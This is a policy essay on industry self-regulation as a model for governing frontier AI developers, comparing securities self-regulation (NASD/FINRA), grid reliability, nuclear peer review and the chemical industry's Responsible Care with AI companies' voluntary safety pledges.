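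An earlier text on sharing information and assistance (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have let the government seek an injunction against companies "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the Senate bill, once the companies have proved their good faith and purpose, the Attorney General can stop them only by showing that their conduct would probably increase AI risks overall, so the companies could keep an agreement that did some good for safety even if it ruined a small competitor.

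Thomas proposes that the president use an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among AI developers, who could then form a preliminary version of an industry body. Under the U.S. Code's *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*, the president must first find conditions that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". AI-assisted attacks on power grids might well meet that test. A government sponsor then works out the agreement with industry. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC, must find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve the purpose. Officials supervise the participants' meetings, and the agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

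In return, participants get a defence to civil and criminal antitrust claims for what they do to develop or carry out the agreement. They have to prove that the agreement covered their conduct, and they lose the defence if their purpose was to break the antitrust laws. The Energy Department already uses this procedure for a consortium of nuclear fuel companies, and the Justice Department has approved the consortium's updated agreement.

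Shared tests and incident reports would fit easily into such an agreement. A pause might fit if the government accepted that nothing milder would work. A joint refusal to host outsiders' models would be much harder to get approved, because the Attorney General would have to explain why the hosts couldn't each decide for themselves.

The agreement would be voluntary, so it wouldn't bind outsiders. But if the Attorney General approved a joint refusal, a developer that lost its hosting would also lose most of its antitrust case. Its best chance to object would be while the participants were still drafting the agreement, because the statute lets interested parties submit their views then. The Senate bill would not give it that opportunity.

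## How did securities self-regulation come to cover every broker?

Membership in the private body that regulated American stockbrokers was voluntary for its first forty-four years. Congress made it compulsory in 1983. For nearly two decades before that, a government agency had directly regulated the brokers who didn't join. FINRA, the body's successor and the model for SAFA, gets its authority over outsiders from a series of statutes.

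### A code that bankers couldn't enforce

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC but left much of the policing to the stock exchanges, which were private clubs of brokers with their own rulebooks. William O. Douglas, who became the SEC's chairman in 1937, wanted the exchanges to lead. He said that "government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door," and he hoped never to use it. The Cato Institute quoted this passage in an August 2026 essay on AI regulation.

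Congress had practical reasons for relying on private bodies, according to the SEC's *Exemption for Certain Exchange Members* (2023). Regulating the securities industry's inner workings from Washington looked too expensive. Industry practices were also so complicated that whoever wrote the rules had to know them in detail, and a private body could demand fair dealing as well as obedience to the law.

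The exchanges had no authority in the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade directly with each other and with the public. McGowan's *The NASD* (1974) describes an early attempt to regulate it. Investment bankers wrote a code of conduct under the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency whose codes had the force of law. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the agency's statute, and the code became voluntary. About 90 percent of registered brokers wanted to keep it, and the group behind it had 1,617 members the next year. Even so, a history that Congress published in 1959 called enforcement without legislative authority "impossible".

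### Voluntary membership with a price for staying out

The Maloney Act of 1938 let brokers form associations and register them with the SEC. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939, and no rival association ever did. The Act required the NASD to admit almost any broker with a clean record and barred it from fixing prices or minimum profits. A broker it punished could appeal to the SEC, which could reduce but not increase the penalty, and then to the courts.

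Nobody had to join the NASD, but members could refuse non-members the discounts they gave each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is selling new bonds to the public at $100 each. An NASD member could buy them from the firm managing the sale for $98 and earn $2 on each. A non-member would pay $100, like any other customer, and earn nothing. Non-members also couldn't take part in new issues that members managed. By the early 1960s, according to McGowan, most brokers had to belong to the NASD to stay in business.

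So the NASD could bind nonmember brokers long before the law required them to join. Its rule on discounts worked much like the fashion guild's boycott, except that Congress had authorized the rule and the SEC supervised the NASD.

The SEC sometimes used its authority over the NASD to protect weaker firms from the majority. In 1942 NASD members voted to require at least $5,000 in capital from general securities firms, and the SEC disapproved the rule. In another case, the NASD punished dealers for selling an Indiana utility's bonds below the agreed price. Similar bonds usually sold within 11 days, but these took 103, and many dealers had cut the price. The SEC set the penalties aside because the Maloney Act gave the NASD no power to enforce price agreements.

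### A public regulator for the brokers who stayed out

Some firms still refused to join. Mutual fund dealers in particular objected to regulation by their competitors. They had to obey the securities laws, but no private body examined them or set standards for their salesmen.

The NASD also had trouble regulating its own members. Until 1962, nine of its thirteen districts had no permanent examiners. About 1 percent of candidates failed its test for salesmen, and when the NASD made the test more comprehensive, 33 percent failed. SEC (1963), a study of the markets requested by Congress, concluded that a self-regulator without government oversight is "motivated by self-interest to lean toward the lesser degree". It also found that the NASD had tended to improve only when the SEC or Congress was about to act, though in its view the association had basically proved itself.

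Congress dealt with both problems in the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964* (1964). The NASD gained the power to set standards of training and to discipline a salesman without first proceeding against the firm. Brokers outside the NASD came under the SEC's direct regulation in a program called SECO, for "SEC only". They paid fees to the SEC and had to pass an examination comparable to the NASD's. (The NASD administered it for the SEC.)

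Brokers now had to have a regulator, but they could choose which one. Few chose the SEC, whose program had 455 firms in 1969 and 276 in mid-1973, when the NASD had more than 3,600. Joining the SEC's program didn't entitle a broker to NASD members' discounts, so brokers may have chosen the NASD for the discounts rather than because they preferred to have competitors regulate them.

### More power for the SEC in 1975

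The SEC's authority over the exchanges was still weaker in some respects than its authority over the NASD. In a 1973 letter, the SEC supported a bill to make the two more comparable and strengthen its oversight of both. The *Securities Acts Amendments of 1975* did so. Most new rules of an exchange or association now needed the SEC's approval, and the SEC could rewrite existing ones. It could also review decisions to discipline a member, refuse an applicant or cut someone off from services. Harold Silver had needed an antitrust lawsuit to challenge being cut off.

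### Why Congress abolished the choice

In June 1983 Congress ended the SECO program and moved its firms, by then about 600, to the NASD. Cost seems to have been a bigger reason than misconduct. SEC (1984) reported that the agency had 3 percent fewer staff than two years earlier but was bringing 37 percent more enforcement cases. The program required the SEC to run a second inspection service for firms in the same business as the NASD's members. Moving the firms shifted that work to an organisation that brokers paid for. The NASD, which stood to gain members, had campaigned for the law with the SEC.

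Brokers who distrusted their competitors could no longer choose to answer only to public officials. Their protection now depended on how well the SEC supervised the NASD.

The law makes membership a condition of a licence that brokers already needed. Under the U.S. Code, a broker's registration with the SEC doesn't take effect until the broker has joined a securities association or, if it trades only on one exchange, that exchange. The SEC may grant exemptions, and one grew far beyond its original purpose. In 1965 the SEC excused exchange members that earned no more than $1,000 a year from trading elsewhere. In 1976 it stopped counting income from trades that a firm made for itself through another broker toward that limit. High-speed trading firms later relied on this exemption. In April 2023, the 64 brokers that remained outside FINRA traded $405 billion of listed shares off the exchanges,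 and one firm accounted for more than half of that.

The SEC narrowed the exemption that year, despite objections that other regulators already covered these firms and that FINRA membership would cost too much. A law for frontier developers could leave a similar gap if it exempted models trained with less than a fixed amount of compute and developers then learned to build dangerous models below that threshold.

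### The missing eighths

The NASD also ran a stock market, Nasdaq, which opened in 1971. Dealers called market makers quoted one price for buying a share and a slightly higher price for selling it, and made money from the gap, or spread. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar, so the narrowest normal spread was 12.5 cents. If dealers quoted only even eighths, such as $20.00 and $20.25, the narrowest spread was 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them would then lose $250 instead of $125.

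Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found almost no odd-eighth quotes for 70 of 100 actively traded Nasdaq stocks, including Apple. Trading activity and the other usual influences on spreads couldn't explain the pattern, which raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding to keep spreads wider than competition would allow.

Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. In *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie, Harris and Schultz (1994) found that dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft suddenly began using odd eighths on May 27, and that average spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple followed on the next trading day.

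Godek's *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* (1996) attributed the pattern to a more innocent cause, preference trading, in which brokers send orders to favoured dealers rather than to whoever quotes the best price. A dealer then gains little by narrowing its spread. This could explain a stable pattern, but it doesn't easily explain why spreads nearly halved in a day.

The publicity led to investigations by the Justice Department and the SEC. The SEC (1996) report found that many dealers had followed the convention and that some had harassed those who broke it, though it didn't find that they had all expressly agreed to it. It also found that the NASD had known of the evidence since 1990. That June, a member of the NASD's trading committee described the convention as an "ethic". The committee decided that a dealers' trade association should handle the matter, and the NASD didn't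 investigate. In a 1992 memo to management, a senior executive described the convention and the pressure on dealers who broke it, but management didn't investigate either. After the academic study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the problem and paid for research to discredit the study. At some point it had also made a contract with an outside economist that let it block publication of his results for $1,000.

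Dealers' influence also affected whom the NASD punished and whom it admitted. Some small brokerages used an automatic system for small orders that forced dealers to trade at their quoted prices, and dealers hated it. The NASD set up a telephone line for reporting misuse of the system and sent examiners on special sweeps. When these brokerages filed several thousand complaints that dealers weren't honouring their quotes, an NASD committee dismissed most of the complaints under criteria that contradicted the NASD's own rule. In New York, committees drawn largely from dealer firms delayed applications from brokers who seemed likely to use the system, or admitted them only with restrictions that the rules didn't allow.

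This is good evidence of capture, because the same group benefited from what the NASD ignored, what it pursued and whom it kept out. The SEC had held broad powers over the NASD since 1975, which made a remedy possible but did not ensure that anyone would notice the problem. It acted only after two economists had published their analysis of the quotes.

The NASD settled in August 1996 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It had already given people from outside the industry a majority on its board and put its regulatory work and the Nasdaq market into separate subsidiaries. In the settlement, it promised to spend $100 million over five years on surveillance and enforcement. According to the SEC announcement, it also had to adopt objective admission standards, use professional hearing officers, shield its staff from members' commercial interests, and hire an independent consultant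 to check that it complied. New rules, phased in from January 1997, brought prices from rival electronic networks into Nasdaq's displayed quotes (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Dealers separately paid about $1 billion to settle an antitrust class action.

### FINRA today

In 2007 the NASD, which had already sold Nasdaq, merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA. More than 3,200 member firms fund it, mainly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trades. FINRA's by-laws require the board to have more public governors than industry governors. Members elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small and large firms. The board's chairman in 2026, Scott Curtis, was also chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James, according to FINRA (2026).

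If FINRA's examiners think a firm has overcharged its customers, the enforcement staff can offer a settlement, which is how most cases end, or file a complaint. A hearing officer who works for FINRA hears the complaint, usually with two panellists from the industry. The firm can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. Expulsion usually ends a broker's business, and after a court ruling in 2024 FINRA changed its procedure so that firms could get SEC review before an expulsion takes effect.

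Most of FINRA's work is routine. One program alerts firms to suspicious patterns so they can correct them quickly. In 2025, firms resolved 602 alerts from three newly added patterns. FINRA argues that this protects markets better than "identifying problems from the sidelines". That is plausible for technical mistakes, but a regulator can take cooperation too far. In 1996 the SEC criticised the NASD for treating members as customers, even asking them to rate its examiners.

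### How well has it worked?

The SEC checks private regulators partly by re-examining brokers they have already examined. GAO's *Securities Regulation* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, noted that these checks had found hundreds of violations that the private regulators missed. The GAO acknowledged that it couldn't compare the two kinds of regulator properly because the law restricted its access to the private ones.

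The most damaging failures came to light in 2008 and 2009. Bernard Madoff's brokerage had belonged to the NASD and then FINRA for decades when his Ponzi scheme collapsed. FINRA said he ran the fraud through an investment advisory business, over which it had no authority. But a review FINRA commissioned found that its examiners had missed opportunities to investigate further. It also found that FINRA had received several warnings about Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit through a member firm. The SEC also missed Madoff's fraud, despite detailed complaints, so it is hard to blame self-regulation alone.

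Arbitration is another long-standing complaint. Brokers' contracts usually send customers' disputes to FINRA's arbitrators instead of a court, and a customer who wins may still get nothing. *NASD Proposal Regarding Unpaid Awards* describes owners moving a brokerage's assets into a new company to escape its debts. NASD changed its rules in 2003 to try to prevent this. Yet the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, a group of investors' lawyers, calculated that about a third of the awards investors won in 2013 went unpaid. FINRA answered that most disputes settle, so unpaid awards are a small share of all cases, and that it suspends firms that don't pay. Since 2022 it has also been able to make high-risk firms set money aside.

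Small firms have complained that large ones run the organisation. In 1998 the law firm Singer Frumento LLP, working for an association of independent brokers, objected to a proposal that would have guaranteed small firms only 2.9 percent of the board's votes. FINRA now reserves three seats for them and says it has streamlined first examinations and now examines lower-risk firms less often where warranted. Three seats are still too few to block a rule, so small firms depend on the public governors and the SEC to take their side.

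### Government by another name?

The Cato Institute essay draws on this history to argue that each failure leads to more federal supervision, until "self-regulation gradually becomes federal administration by another name". It accepts that some of the supervision was justified but warns that an AI body could end up just as slow as the agency it was meant to avoid.

Control over brokers' rules moved to the government, especially in 1975, and government review delays rule changes. In May 2026, for example, the SEC opened formal proceedings on a FINRA proposal to simplify the rules on brokers' outside jobs, with comments and rebuttals running into June. A few more months hardly matter for a rule like that, but a test for frontier AI models could be out of date by the time a regulator approved it.

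Much of the daily work, however, moved from the SEC to the NASD and later FINRA. In 1983 the SEC handed the NASD 600 firms it had been inspecting itself, and in 2023 it wanted more traders inside FINRA, partly so that FINRA could decide for itself when to investigate them. The people who examine brokers are still private employees paid by brokers. The NASD also came to look more like a government agency because paid staff replaced volunteers from member firms, but that change would probably have happened under any supervisor with thousands of firms to inspect.

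Graham Steele, a former assistant Treasury secretary and a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute, argued in September 2026 that financial SROs can't replace public oversight. The Nasdaq case strongly supports him, since the NASD had the evidence for years but didn't act until a public regulator made it. But public oversight also needs adequate funding. The SEC gave up regulating brokers directly when it was short of staff, and it missed Madoff's fraud. So Steele's conclusion doesn't rule out a private body that works under a capable public one.

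### What frontier AI shares with the broker market

The conditions that led Congress to rely on brokers also exist in frontier AI. The work is technical and changes quickly, and AI companies employ many of the people who understand it best. Customers can't easily tell a careful company from a careless one, so a scandal at one can hurt the others.

Joseph Hoefer, of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy, suggests in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) that an AI body could follow the same path and start with voluntary members. He notes that Congress didn't generally require brokers to join an SRO until 1983. But even when membership was voluntary, the NASD had a statute behind its rules, an agency that reviewed its decisions and permission to withhold discounts from nonmembers. SAFA, as planned, has none of these. Neither does the Frontier Model Forum, which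 according to Lawfare lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. A closer precedent for both is the bankers' code after 1935, which had wide support but no means of enforcement.

Another difference, which Hoefer does acknowledge, is the number of members. FINRA has 3,200 brokers, so no single one can easily dominate it, and a hearing panel can usually include people who don't compete with the accused firm. An AI body might have six members, all direct rivals. Public governors would then matter much more than they do at FINRA, but they would also depend more on the companies for technical advice.

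Brokers also need each other, because they trade together every day and share in the sale of new securities, so losing members' discounts hurt their business. A frontier developer doesn't need its rivals' cooperation to release a model, although it may need their cloud services. It doesn't need a federal licence either, so Congress would have to create a registration requirement before it could make membership a condition of registration.

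Harm from AI can also be harder to trace and repair. A cheated investor usually knows which broker to complain to and can sometimes get the money back. If an AI-assisted attack disables a hospital's computers, the people harmed may never learn which model the attackers used, and a refund would not undo the damage.

Outsiders would find it harder to detect when an AI regulator has been captured by the companies it oversees. Christie and Schultz exposed the Nasdaq dealers because they could get records of the dealers' quotes. The equivalent records for a frontier model are its internal test results, and outsiders usually see only what the developer chooses to publish.

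## Do voluntary safety bodies work without a regulator behind them?

The NASD had a statute behind it from the start, so its history doesn't show how a private safety body fares without one. Electricity, nuclear power and chemicals are better tests. In all three industries, one company's failure can hurt the others, and the companies wrote safety rules for themselves that no law required them to follow.

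### Voluntary rules for the power grid

Utilities across eastern North America share a single grid, so a fault in one company's area can black out cities several states away. In November 1965, one such fault cut power to about 30 million people. The utilities responded in 1968 by founding a reliability council, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and their engineers wrote its rules. One rule gave a control room 30 minutes to return the system to a safe state after losing an important line. A utility that broke the rule might get angry calls from its neighbours, but NERC couldn't fine it.

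Utilities were more tempted to break the rules in the 1990s, when many of them began to compete. Training and tree-trimming cost money, and a neighbouring utility might bear much of the cost of a failure. NERC itself asked Congress for enforceable rules, but the legislation stalled.

Soon after 2 p.m. on August 14, 2003, the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and its operators didn't realise for more than an hour. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and shut down. The operators could have contained the problem by cutting power to part of the Cleveland area, but they didn't know how serious it was. Soon after 4 p.m. the failure spread, and within minutes about 50 million people in eight states and Ontario had no electricity. NS Energy's *USA . BLACKOUTS* puts the damage at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

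An American and Canadian inquiry found at least seven violations of NERC's rules, four of them by FirstEnergy. The company hadn't made its system safe within the required 30 minutes, warned its neighbours, used its monitoring tools properly or trained its operators well enough. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004) called the blackout preventable and asked, "first and foremost", for mandatory rules with substantial penalties. The inquiry also wanted NERC's funding to be independent of the companies it oversaw, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). It found the causes "strikingly similar" to those of earlier blackouts, which NERC's members had spent 35 years trying to learn from.

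### A regulator that can return a rule but not rewrite it

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 made reliability standards binding on every user, owner and operator of the main transmission grid, whether or not it belongs to NERC. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), a government agency, chose NERC in 2006 to write and enforce the standards, and the first 83 became mandatory in June 2007. A serious violation could now bring a fine of up to $1 million a day. FirstEnergy had paid no fine for breaking NERC's rules in 2003, but Florida Power & Light paid $25 million over a blackout in 2008.

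A team of industry experts drafts a new standard, which normally needs a two-thirds vote, with utilities, large customers and other groups voting separately. FERC can then approve it or send it back with objections. It can also order NERC to deal with a particular problem, but it can't write the standard itself. The law requires FERC to give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on how a standard affects competition. The SEC has more power over FINRA, because it can rewrite FINRA's rules.

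This division of power can work quickly. In April 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. The following March, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard in November.

Voluntary guidance can leave a known danger unaddressed for years. After cold weather shut down power plants in Texas in February 2011, staff from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) recommended that owners protect their plants against freezing. NERC then issued guidance that owners were free to ignore. In February 2021 the plants froze again, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August.

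It's hard to say how much the 2005 law has improved reliability overall. Trees growing into major lines now seldom cause outages, and no blackout on the scale of 2003 struck the eastern grid in the next twenty years. But blackouts affecting tens of millions of people had struck it only twice in about forty years, including 2003. Even if that rate had continued, there would have been about a 37 percent chance of twenty years without one. The Texas freeze is more informative, because owners had written recommendations for a decade and many didn't follow them while they were voluntary.

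### Nuclear operators who inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the country's nuclear utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, treats INPO as a surprising success for self-regulation. The utilities were hostages of each other because another accident at any plant might have led the public to demand that every plant close.

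INPO sends a team to each plant for a couple of weeks about every two years. Many of the team's members are operators and engineers on loan from other utilities. They watch shift changes, repairs and drills, and might notice that operators habitually silence an alarm without checking its cause. The team briefs the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but it has shown the chief executives at their annual meeting how their plants compare.

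A poor rating from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can raise a utility's premiums with the industry's mutual insurer. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of federal nuclear regulation, notes that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. So although membership is formally voluntary, utilities have little practical choice.

A federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, also makes the utilities partly liable for each other's accidents. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor owner has to contribute, currently up to about $160 million per reactor. The owner of ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for another company's accident. Devanney thinks the utilities founded INPO because Three Mile Island made them notice this liability. But in 1979 the limit was only $5 million per reactor, so fear of a general shutdown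 was probably the stronger motive.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can close a nuclear plant. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* quotes Rees's description of it as the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO, the industry's own safety body, needed the NRC's power at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant whose managers it had criticised for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's directors a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left.

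The average American nuclear reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Over the same period, reactors' output rose from under 60 percent of their potential to about 90 percent.

INPO probably deserves some of the credit for making US nuclear plants safer, but nobody knows how much. After Three Mile Island, the NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms and stationed more inspectors at plants. Some of the worst plants closed, and in the 1990s utilities began selling power on open markets, where a reactor that kept running earned more. Researchers can't compare INPO's members with non-members, because every operator joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, mention this as a general problem in studying industries with few firms.

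INPO and the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) have also failed together. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's lid, leaving less than half an inch of steel lining to contain the cooling water. INPO's reviewers and the NRC's inspectors had both missed the corrosion. The two organisations still work closely, and INPO helped to prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Because INPO works alongside a strong regulator, its record is not evidence of how a private body would perform alone.

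### Chemical companies that joined and polluted more

Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's safety program, is much closer to what SAFA could do by itself. Researchers can also measure its effect, because most chemical companies never joined.

Responsible Care grew out of the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people. Polls found that Americans blamed chemical companies in general, and in 1989 the industry's main trade association made the program a condition of membership. Its codes listed more than 100 management practices but let each company choose its own targets. A company that had to reduce waste could redesign a production process or use less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and when King and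 Lenox published their study in 2000, the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

King and Lenox studied the toxic emissions that 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below the amount they estimated was normal for a plant of its size and type.

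Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. Once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, so their study is better evidence that the program didn't help than that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, but after 1990 only the non-members began to improve faster. King and Lenox suggest that membership was a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look like careful ones.

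Companies chose whether to join, which weakens the comparison. If those that expected to struggle with pollution joined to get help, their slow progress would make the program look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, local pressure might force a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then requires less extra work, because the company already has to do some of it. If the company joins, its plant in Louisiana comes under the program too, although nothing in Louisiana has changed.

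They used differences of this kind among 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 to estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of cuts. The method assumes that companies don't carry cleaner techniques from New Jersey to Louisiana, which some surely do. An earlier draft with fewer plants found increases in only some versions of the analysis. So the exact figure is less certain than the finding that members didn't pollute less.

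The same two economists got a very different result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. A second method gave a much smaller reduction, of about two-thirds of an accident. The likeliest explanation is that accidents damage the company's own plant, while pollution harms its neighbours. If so, a voluntary AI body would probably do more to protect developers' own customers than to protect other people.

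### Outside certification didn't fix it

From 2005, the association required members to get certificates from outside auditors. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared members' plants with other plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and found no discernible effect on emissions. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents.

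Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, since accidents are rare and emissions vary a lot from year to year. But the auditors may have made little difference because they certified a company's management system, not its emissions, so a plant that polluted heavily could pass if its paperwork was excellent. The auditors that companies promised to hire under the White House Accord will also assess internal controls, and their audits could have the same weakness.

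### What nuclear power had that the others lacked

In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King writes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that they evaluate members impartially, often through third parties. He also says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise", which is hard to reconcile with the two certification studies. Evidence from the three industries suggests that effective programs need slightly more than the conditions King lists.

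| | Grid before 2007 | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | No, hundreds of utilities | Yes, a few dozen | No, about 1,500 | Yes |
| Shared liability | Weak | Strong, by law | Shared reputation only | Shared reputation only |
| Visible performance | Mostly after a failure | To peers, the insurer and the NRC | Emissions were public | Partly, and mostly by the developer's choice |
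| No easy exit | Utilities could ignore the rules | Yes, because of insurance | Companies could leave or never join | Companies can drop or rewrite their pledges |
| Credible regulator | Not for reliability | Yes | For pollution laws, but not for the codes | Some powers, mostly not tied to the pledges |

Nuclear power met all five conditions, so its success doesn't show which of them mattered most. The chemical industry's record suggests that visible performance isn't enough on its own, because members did no better than non-members even though anyone could look up a plant's emissions.

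### Have AI companies kept their voluntary promises?

Frontier AI clearly meets only the first condition. It has few leading companies, which should make it easy to agree on rules and notice who breaks them. But these companies have little financial reason to police each other. Although a scandal at Meta might damage public trust in Google's models, no law would require Google to pay part of Meta's costs.

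AI companies' safety performance is also harder to see than chemical companies'. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for public evidence that each company had kept its promises. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI at 83 percent and Apple at 13 percent. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting their models' trained parameters.

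A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and most of the promises didn't require them to publish anything. But the White House had set up no way to monitor compliance, so nobody else was checking. The promises were also worded so loosely that the two people scoring each answer disagreed at first on almost a quarter of them.

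Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent, and the other companies averaged 41 percent. So the forum, unlike Responsible Care, doesn't seem to have attracted the worst performers. But the gap doesn't show that the forum improved its members. The six members were among the largest developers, with the most staff to write public reports, and Wang and colleagues had no scores from before the companies joined.

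Later promises have been just as hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' plans for managing severe risks against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

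Even a fairly specific promise can lead to an argument that no one has the authority to settle. Google has promised new safety evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a Google spokesperson, asked whether the company had published new risk evaluations, replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model. A team like those the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends to nuclear plants could have gone into the company and formed its own view.

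#### Leaving is easy

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Eight hadn't done so by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They seem to have suffered no particular penalty.

Other companies published a promise and later weakened it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Its main reason was that a company that pauses alone falls behind its rivals. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

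OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). One of its seven reviewers objected to how all the developers' frameworks let a company apply its rules less strictly if competitors don't apply similar ones. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk and that several reviewers share its worries. Mistral, which got the lowest grade, complained that the index penalises open-weight models. These are fair reasons to discount the grades, but they don't affect the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

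Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge is reasonable, and it is also an argument against relying on voluntary pledges. A promise that lapses when competitors don't match it protects the public least when competition is fiercest. A reactor owner that abandoned INPO's standards for the same reason would risk losing its insurance and facing an NRC inspection.

#### Regulators with some power

The US government can act forcefully against an AI developer. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. But the department cited national security, not a broken safety commitment. The NRC backed up INPO by acting against plants that INPO had already judged deficient. By contrast, a developer that keeps its safety pledges does little to reduce its risk of a surprise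 export order.

California's law comes closer to giving voluntary promises legal force. Since January 2026 it has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework, published in May, promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that OpenAI has broken the law at least three times. OpenAI has published no tiers for the models it has released since May, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

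OpenAI says it is confident that it complies. It evaluated the models under a different internal framework, but the Midas Project says that framework doesn't assess loss of control. Unlike the argument over Deep Think, this dispute could end in court, with a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. FERC can fine a utility as much for a single day of a violation.

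The law also lets companies decide what to promise. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini. A developer that finds its own framework too demanding can publish a weaker one, as long as it explains the change.

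## How far does the US Constitution let a private body bind the unwilling?

Congress could go further than California and order every frontier developer, including non-members, to follow SAFA's rules. But the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give a private body. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may exercise that power only if a public agency adequately supervises them. Courts have been working out what counts as adequate supervision for ninety years.

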